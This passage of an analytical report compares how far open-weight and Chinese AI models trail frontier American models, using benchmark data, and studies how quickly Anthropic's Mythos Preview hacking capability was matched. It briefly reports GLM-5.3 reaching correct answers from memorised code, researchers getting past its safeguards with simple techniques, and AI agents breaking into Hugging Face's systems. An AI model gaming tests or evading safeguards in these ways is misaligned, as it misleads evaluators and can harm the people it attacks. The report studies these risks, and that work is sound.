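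- CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking test that V4 took only in part, with CAISI estimating the rest statistically
- ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning that CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard

They are right about the arithmetic. V4 scored 33 to 39 percentage points below GPT-5.5 on those three tests and at most 7 points below on the other six. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, and the benchmarks within each area equally. Across the nine tests V4 took, the three tests with the large gaps therefore carry half of the total weight, while three mathematics tests together carry a fifth.

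The eight-month estimate could still be right. On most of the other six benchmarks, both models scored above 90%, where even a large difference in ability barely changes the score. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the three after seeing the results. That can't be ruled out for DeepSeek's selection. The different scoring of ARC-AGI-2 applied to every model in the comparison. Only PortBench has to be taken on trust, because CAISI's July report lists the hacking test as public, and the ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, keeps the ARC-AGI-2 questions. Publishing PortBench's tasks would let outsiders check them, but would also let developers train on them.

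Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI and Epoch test programming with a bare command line and a fixed budget, without the specialised tools, such as Claude Code, that models learn to use in training. Such tests surely understate what the models can do, but they distort the gap only if they understate one side more than the other, and the critics don't show which side that would be. Brand, who wrote most of the criticism, thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

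Their best evidence against CAISI was that the ECI had shown a gap of only three to seven months since early 2025. But that range is for the best open-weight model at each date, which was not V4 by Epoch's scores. In the data Epoch used in September 2026, V4 scores 149.2, between OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5, which puts it 8.5 to 10.4 months behind the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, scores 151.0 and was 5.0 to 6.4 months behind. The ECI therefore supports CAISI's figure for V4. It also suggests that CAISI was wrong to treat V4 as the best Chinese model, and that eight months was too long for China as a whole.

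## How far open-weight and Chinese models have trailed since 2023

Writers often give one figure for how far open-weight and Chinese models trail the leading American ones, because most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. That would have been a mistake in 2023 and 2024, when the best open-weight models generally came from the American company Meta. In Epoch AI's data from October 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, scores 128 on the ECI, and Qwen2-72B, released a month earlier by the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 125. DeepSeek's V3 passed both in December 2024 with 132.

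The lags of open-weight and Chinese models could differ again. In mid-2026 the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, a closed model. It scored only half a point higher than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model. If Chinese companies stop publishing their best weights, open-weight models could fall further behind the frontier while Chinese models stay as close to it as before.

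### Average lags on the Epoch index

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. The gap in score was about 7 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Epoch found that the gap was only slightly larger from January to May 2026, at four months and 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11 points). Epoch thinks four months may be an underestimate, because open models do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models.

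Epoch AI measures the gap between countries by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

The 14-month gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. That gap was only partly specific to China, since GPT-4 also stayed ahead of every other American company's models for about a year. OpenAI's o3 is a better example of a long lead over China in particular. It came out in April 2025, and no Chinese model had beaten it by the end of the year. By Epoch AI's later scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 beat it in late January 2026, a little over nine months after its release.

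Much of the difference between the open models' lag of three or four months and the Chinese models' lag of seven probably comes from the counting rules. The one-point rule for Chinese models is much stricter than the statistical ties that Epoch accepted for open ones. Without those ties, the open models' lag in 2026 was six months, close to the Chinese average. Meta's strong open models in 2023 and 2024 may explain some of the remaining difference.

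### CAISI's tests

In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but found it worse at hacking and software engineering than even Claude Opus 4, released that May. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56% of the tasks, compared with 67% for Opus 4. It beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier.

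Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI concluded in July that it had probably been the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then 19 days old. CAISI agreed that no open-weight model was better at coding, but on PortBench, its unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. It scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, it scored half a point higher than Opus 4.8.

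CAISI seems to have tested GLM-5.2 fairly. As with DeepSeek V4, it ran the model itself and checked its set-up against published scores. It used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests because scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models so that refusals would not lower their scores. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but the models tested differ slightly from what customers can use. The lag is a little longer by Epoch AI's scores, which place GLM-5.2 between GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November. That puts it about seven to eight months behind at its release.

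### Are followers catching up faster?

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that open models are catching up faster in each successive era of language models. It divides their history into three eras, each of which begins when a closed laboratory makes a new kind of advance that other laboratories then work out and copy. For each era, the study chose typical benchmarks, set the era's best result on each to 100, and averaged the results. It then looked for the first open model to match the closed model that began the era.

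| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | about 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |

The 17 months start in March 2023, when OpenAI made GPT-3.5 Turbo available to developers. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would make the gap almost 20 months. The last era has two rows because most experts date it from Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.2 did better on the chosen tests.

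Cloutier and colleagues call the halving "remarkably consistent", but three eras give only two ratios, and a fall from 8.5 months to 6 is much less than a halving. The choice of models also affects the dates. Llama 3.1-405B scored 86 when it needed only 75.7 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, so some untested open model may have got there earlier. The figure for the reasoning era is even more doubtful. In the study of 17 benchmarks described in the previous section, DeepSeek's original R1 matched o1-preview on several thresholds after only 4.3 months. If that is the right figure for the era, open models have not caught up any faster since.

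The tests probably favour open models as well. The authors picked recent benchmarks to limit memorisation, but they concede that developers can prepare for public ones. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests of agents, but they prefer Fable for their daily work, and Kimi K3 scores lower than Fable 5 on Epoch's index. Florian Brand, whose criticism of CAISI appeared in the previous section, helped to choose the models and benchmarks, which may be one reason the results are more favourable to open models than CAISI's are.

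Even if the catch-up times are right, leaders now do more in the same number of months. thezvi made this point about Kimi K3, writing that the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now." Cloutier and colleagues found that the leading laboratories released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic one. At those rates, the 8.5 months an open model took to match o1-preview covered about two releases, while a gap of 4.8 to 6 months in 2026 covers about three or four.

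Epoch's averages show no comparable shrinkage. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 showed a widening one. These results can be reconciled with the SemiAnalysis study, which gives lead windows for only one or two levels of capability in each era, whereas Epoch averages the lag over every day. Followers could copy each big advance sooner and still be as far behind on an average day as before, because big advances now come more often.

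### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 convinced some observers that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that the commanding American lead was gone and that K3 had caught up with models that had defined the frontier only weeks earlier. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Fedasiuk argued that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. K3 did not look like a fluke, because two weeks later Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max appeared to match or exceed Fable 5 on leading benchmarks (Business Standard, 2026).

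Much of the case for K3 came from users' votes on Arena. K3 ranked first in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), with a rating of 1,679 against 1,631 for Fable 5. The Decoder reported that no Chinese model had led that ranking before. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 48-point lead means voters would choose K3's work over Fable 5's about 57% of the time. K3 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, and it cost 40% less to use.

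K3 was much weaker at hard mathematics. It solved about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90%. scaling01 pointed out that K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks did not show this weakness because it included no serious mathematics benchmark. It also included none for long documents or dangerous capabilities, and 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent. Even on this list, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 benchmarks.

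K3 had caught up at some kinds of programming but not in general. Most estimates of its overall lag in the previous section are four to six months, shorter than the usual figure of six to eight months that Fedasiuk disputed. He was right that the usual figure was too long for this model, but his title claimed more than the evidence supported. scaling01 suspected that K3 looked closer than it was because American companies were holding back stronger models.

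### What a gap of 3 percent means

Other reports measure the gap in percentages. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily, cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The same analysts had put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

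As with the Chatbot Arena scores in the first section, how much time these percentage gaps represent depends on how fast scores are rising. Suppose the leader scores 80% on a test and the follower scores 3% less, or 77.6%. Epoch AI found that scores on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or about five points a month. At that pace, a gap of 2.4 points is about two weeks. On an old test where the leader gains only 0.3 points a month, the same gap is eight months. Percentage gaps also tend to shrink as both sides approach full marks, even if the follower is still just as many months behind.

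A percentage gap is meaningless on scales where zero is an arbitrary point. GLM-5.2's ECI score of 152.7 is 5% below the 161.3 of GPT-5.5 Pro, the highest-scoring model in the same data. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the models would be just as many points apart, but GLM-5.2 would be 14% behind. Arena ratings have the same problem. K3's rating in front-end coding was also 3% higher than Fable 5's, but the corresponding 57% share of votes is much more informative.

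Different leaderboards also produce very different percentages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index had the best American model 2.7% ahead in March, while Bloomberg Intelligence found a 9% lead in May, and the American lead surely did not triple in two months. Bloomberg's falling figures are still evidence that Chinese models improved relative to American ones on the tests it used, but they don't measure that improvement in months.

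China Daily also quoted Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who put China two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind since. Epoch's series has never shown a gap as long as two years or as short as three months, so Zhang's figures probably exaggerate how much China has gained.

### The newest American models

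The lags measured above all predate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and none includes Google's Gemini 4. Epoch AI's latest general figure for open models is the one from May 2026, and its newer results each cover a single skill. It found open models about seven months behind on the furniture test in September and a similar lag in cyber capabilities in October.

*DAYJOB*, a recent benchmark from Surge AI, which sells training data, does include a version of Gemini 4. It gives AI agents the work of a tax preparer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. Gemini 4 Argon passed 3.2%, and two Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, passed 1.6% and 1.2%. On this test, the Chinese models were closer to Google's than Google's was to Anthropic's. Estimating the Chinese models' lag in months would require knowing when earlier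 American models reached 1.6%.

New American models soon overtook Kimi K3, which was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. K3's score on Epoch's index makes that plausible as an upper limit. The American models with the closest scores came out in February and March 2026, so China was nine to ten months behind by early December if no later Chinese model has beaten K3. The lag is shorter if any of the newer models from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek scores higher.

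## The Mythos case: how long one dangerous capability stayed exclusive

The lags in the previous section are for general ability, but assessing misuse risk also requires knowing how long a particular dangerous skill stays limited to a few actors. The nearest thing to a test so far is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than earlier models at finding software flaws and building exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Anthropic's staff gained access to a version on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to selected defenders.

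With Mythos Preview, Anthropic faced a small version of the problem that the first developer of transformative AI would face. It had a dangerous capability that no rival had yet shown, it expected others to get it, and it tried to use the time before they did. Mythos Preview was not transformative AI, though, and hacking is a much narrower skill than most writers on lead windows have in mind.

### What the head start was for

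Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the scheme of the same name as a way to give the defenders of critical software a head start. Eleven outside partners joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By the launch, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

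Anthropic did not expect the head start to last. In its launch statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, it warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". It added that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI would probably advance a good deal within months.

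Three other forecasts were about as vague. None gave a number of months, so it is hard to say how accurate they were. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* asked whether the coalition could fix the internet before others caught up. On 28 April, Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the next months. In June, officials from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

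Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to an analysis by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). That count doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities the software's makers fixed, or how many users had installed the fixes by the time comparable models arrived.

### Who caught up, and when

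The table counts months from the announcement on 7 April. Counting from 24 February would add six weeks to each figure.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 (closed) | 162 on Epoch AI's cyber index, against 165 for Mythos Preview | 0.5 |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February | 2.3 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts | 3.3 |
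| By 23 July | Four publicly released closed models | Had completed the same network, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts | at most 3.5 |
| 25 August | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview | 4.6 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Both models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since Britain's AI Security Institute began testing in 2023, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The three-point difference on the cyber index comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, who warn that some of the index's scores rest on only a few tests. OpenAI could hardly have built such a model in 16 days, so the work must have been well under way before the announcement could have helped. Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor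 was therefore at most about two months, counted from 24 February, and less if OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.5 before its release.

GPT-5.5 ended Anthropic's exclusive hold on the capability but did not make it available to everyone. A company with a closed model can screen requests, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. For Glasswing's partners, the lead over open-weight models therefore mattered most.

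### How far open-weight models were behind

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind frontier closed models on cyber tasks. Its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months.

The July figures come from the two kinds of test mentioned in the section on measurement. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow tasks and about seven months behind on simulated networks, which a model has to attack from start to finish. The 70 narrow tasks range from ones that suit a technically minded novice to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind on them. The best-known network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence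 because it has only a few of them, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

These figures compare GLM-5.2 with models released in November 2025 and February 2026, before the jump in April, so they don't measure the length of Mythos Preview's lead. AISI said it could not predict from this result whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. The result did show that followers had kept up with the earlier, slower progress, and at a lower price. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

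Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the gap in October, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index restricted to cyber tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March with 157, and GPT-5.5. Epoch's figure of six to seven months counts back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for almost two months. Counting from the day the weights came out, GLM-5.3 was about four to six months behind, much like GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests. So although Epoch's figure is larger than AISI's, the two are not good evidence that the gap grew between July and October.

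### Matched in part, matched in full

In June, the security site SecureWorld ran a headline saying that GLM-5.2 had "Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding" (*Alert*). CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both could be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. The scores below come from Z.ai's own model page, *GLM-5.3*. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, and ExploitBench tests how far it can get in exploiting them. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's stronger successor to Mythos Preview.

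| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |

All five models score within about seven points of one another on CyberGym, which alone would suggest that Chinese developers had caught up, but Mythos 5 scores more than three times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which alone would suggest that they were well behind. GLM-5.3 leads Mythos 5 on CyberGym by about ten tasks out of 1,507, which could easily be chance. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym at its launch, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. Mythos 5 is much stronger but gained less than a point, so the test probably no longer distinguishes the best models.

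Another weakness of flaw-finding tests is that models may remember the code they are tested on. The security company Irregular examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the problem doesn't obviously favour open or closed models. High scores may therefore partly reflect familiarity with well-known programs, which would help less with unfamiliar ones.

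The clearest example of a partial match is Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes tested together within a week of its announcement. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's nine unsuccessful attempts stopped at about step 15 on average.

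On ExploitBench, K3 completed none of the 41 tasks to the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can hijack the target. The leading models did so on an average of 20 tasks (49%). K3's result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. It still scored 32% on the test, which gives credit for intermediate progress. As in CAISI's own tests, the American models ran without their outer safeguards.

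The notation from the first section helps to show what is going on here. Suppose that a dangerous capability c consists of several skills, c₁ to cₙ, and that T(B, cᵢ) is the date on which follower B acquires skill cᵢ. Then

date of the first partial match = the earliest of T(B, c₁), …, T(B, cₙ)

date of the full match = the latest of T(B, c₁), …, T(B, cₙ).

The two dates coincide only if the follower acquires every skill at once. The date for each skill also gets later as the required reliability rises. K3 could complete the network in July, but in fewer than seven out of ten attempts.

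Reliability matters less when an attacker can keep trying. With a 10% chance of success each time, 12 attempts give a better than 70% chance of at least one success. A model can fail any number of times in the simulated network, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a well-defended network, a failed attempt might alert someone, in which case a model that succeeds seven times in ten would be much more dangerous than one that succeeds once in ten.

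Criminals may not need a full match. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most criminal hacking, so a weaker model that criminals can run privately could help them at many stages. If Saxe is right, the date of the partial match matters more for ordinary crime, while the date of the full match matters more for attacks on well-defended targets, which need rare skill.

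### GLM-5.3 and the eleven-day delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after it released GLM-5.2. It used the same base model and only extended the later stages of training, yet the ExploitBench score more than doubled. Z.ai wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The company had deliberately trained the model to find flaws but, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, had not meant to improve exploitation so much. The same article cited Kimi K3's zero successes in 41 tasks as a sign that alarm about open-weight models might be exaggerated, but by then that result no longer showed what the best open-weight model could do.

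Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference well within chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has a motive to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous, but the result also shows how short Anthropic's own lead was. Epoch's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, at five points below it.

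Open-weight models were further behind the newest closed ones. On another exploitation test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, while Mythos 5 completed 181 in two hours and 247 in six. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's cyber index with 171 points, 11 more than GLM-5.3. A follower can match a dangerous model from April and still be well behind the best models of August, so the Mythos lead could end while the leading developers stay ahead.

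Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. It gave selected security partners early access and reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that as far as Wagner knew, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the weights came out on 25 August, three days early.

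The delay therefore lasted 11 days, extending the time between Mythos Preview's announcement and the release of a comparable open-weight model from 129 days to 140. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai could monitor people who used the model through its own service, but acknowledged that it would lose control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. Nathan Lambert, one of the critics of CAISI's tests, argued in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that this kind of safety "barely matters" when open weights are on the way. He thought that another developer would publish a similar model if Z.ai held back, and that models with these skills are becoming smaller and easier to run.

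Lambert is probably right about the safeguards. Simple techniques got Fasano and colleagues past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The delay could still have been useful if the partners spent it fixing flaws that GLM-5.3 had found. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, but a team can't fix many of them in 11 days.

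### Whether the head start was long enough

Glasswing's partners had about four and a half months before the release of GLM-5.3's weights let anyone download a model roughly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. The forecast in the section on measurement was that Chinese models would need about 11 months to match Mythos Preview's general capability. A follower that concentrates on one skill can evidently catch up in that skill much sooner.

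There is little public evidence that attackers took advantage of the capability once it stopped being exclusive. Blanco reports that by 6 October, six weeks after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to it. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. But six weeks is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Axios reported that even before GLM-5.3 came out, researchers had found that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

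Exclusive access also hurt defenders outside the scheme. Agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American frontier models prevented it from using them for this work. Z.ai argued more broadly that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should not have to depend on a few companies for access.

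The slowest part of the defence may be getting fixes to users. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders who are first to find and fix a flaw can therefore still leave users exposed if the update takes too long to reach them.

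## The lead over the nearest company, and models kept unreleased

Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released a model that was nearly as good at hacking. Leads over the nearest company are short for general ability too. In Epoch AI's September scores, 11 models took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between March 2025 and June 2026. Six were OpenAI models overtaking other OpenAI models, so first place passed from one company to another five times. OpenAI and Google each took it from the other twice, and Anthropic then took it from OpenAI.

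The top-ranked company has changed at least twice since then. OpenAI regained first place in early September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic took it back on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 to GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes these two as the top models on the index.

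Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, whereas the 17 models that have led since then held it for a median of about seven weeks. Many of those models lost first place to a newer model from the same company, so these figures don't measure how long a company led. In 2025, OpenAI held first place for 216 days in a row with four successive models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* nevertheless took the shorter times as evidence of much fiercer competition.

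### How soon another company catches up

The table shows how long each of the 11 models went unmatched by another company, based on Epoch's September scores. The time is counted even after a model's own developer replaced it. The last row also relies on Epoch's later score for GPT-6 Astra.

| Leading model | Released | Days until another company matched it | Days until a Chinese company matched it |
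|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 March 2025 | 16 (OpenAI) | 116 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 216 (Google) | 286 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | 10 June 2025 | 161 (Google) | 231 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 103 (Google) | 243 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | 42 (Google) | 182 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 23 (OpenAI) | 182 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 126 (Anthropic) | 217 |
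| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 112 (Anthropic) | 161 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 96 (Anthropic) | not by mid-August |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 47 (Anthropic) | not by mid-August |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | about 86 (OpenAI) | not by mid-August |

The median time for another company to catch up was 96 days. Chinese companies took roughly twice as long. By mid-August they had matched eight of the models, after a median of 200 days, compared with 108 days for the nearest company to match the same eight.

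Tiny differences in score can change a row of the table considerably. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 56 days after GPT-5.2 Pro and scored only 0.1 points lower, so the table counts Anthropic as catching up ten weeks later, with Opus 4.7. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out 84 days after o3 and missed its score by 0.15 points. If both near misses counted as matches, the median would fall to 84 days. In an earlier version of Epoch's scores, Opus 4.6 did beat GPT-5.2 Pro, but Fable 5 fell just short of GPT-5.5 Pro.

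Release schedules also explain part of these gaps. Cloutier and colleagues put the release rate for OpenAI and Anthropic at one model every 51 days. If two companies always had equally good models in-house and took turns releasing them 51 days apart, each would top the public ranking for 51 days at a time, although neither was ever ahead. The median time at the top is seven weeks, about what this schedule would produce by itself, so a public gap of a month or two between these companies is weak evidence that one of them is really ahead.

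Which company leads also depends on the test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the ECI and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 on the company's own general index.

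Testers disagreed about the November models in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they thought it was bad at software engineering.

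For much of 2026 Google was well behind the other two. In mid-August its best public model on Epoch's index, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1, slightly less than Moonshot's Kimi K3. That put Google five to six months behind the frontier, no closer than the best Chinese company. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Mantell and Stewart report that it scored 166, level with Fable 5.1 and three points below the leaders. Fable 5.1 had been out for at least 40 days by then, and the frontier usually takes about two and a half months to gain three points, so Google was probably about two months behind.

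Google surely didn't close a gap of three or four months in the few weeks before Argon's release. At the frontier's pace, the nine points between Argon and Google's previous model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, represent almost eight months of progress. The Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper ones, and Google had not released a larger flagship since February. The gap in August was therefore mostly due to the time since Google's last flagship release, and is weak evidence of how far its researchers had got.

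### Finished models that stay in-house

According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI kept GPT-4 unreleased for 218 days after it finished training. The release came in March 2023, so training ended in early August 2022. Claude 3 Opus, the first model to overtake GPT-4, came out in February 2024. OpenAI's lead therefore lasted 352 days from GPT-4's release, or 570 days from the end of its training. The longer figure overstates the lead, because Anthropic must have finished Claude 3 Opus some time before releasing it.

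To correct for this, one needs to know how long both companies held their models. Suppose that company A releases a model first and company B later releases one that is equally good. If A held its finished model for H(A) days and B held its own for H(B) days, then

A's lead by finishing date = A's lead by release date + H(A) − H(B).

The time between two companies' releases equals the lead in development only if both kept their finished models unreleased for equally long. If company A released first but company B held its model longer, the gap between releases overstates A's lead. If B's extra holding time is longer than that gap, B finished first.

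The same formula works for the date on which staff first used a model, which is sometimes easier to find than the end of training. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and Anthropic released Fable 5, which scores within a point of it, on 9 June. By release date, OpenAI was 47 days ahead. But Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, and scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview was about as capable as those two models. If so, Anthropic had this level of capability for 105 days before offering it to the public. If OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.5 Pro for H days before its release, OpenAI's lead by first internal use was

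47 + H − 105 = H − 58 days.

The dates in the first column below are hypothetical. The last one assumes that OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 Pro unreleased for as long as it did GPT-4.

| OpenAI's staff first use GPT-5.5 Pro | Days held | Who had the capability first |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2026 | 0 | Anthropic, by 58 days |
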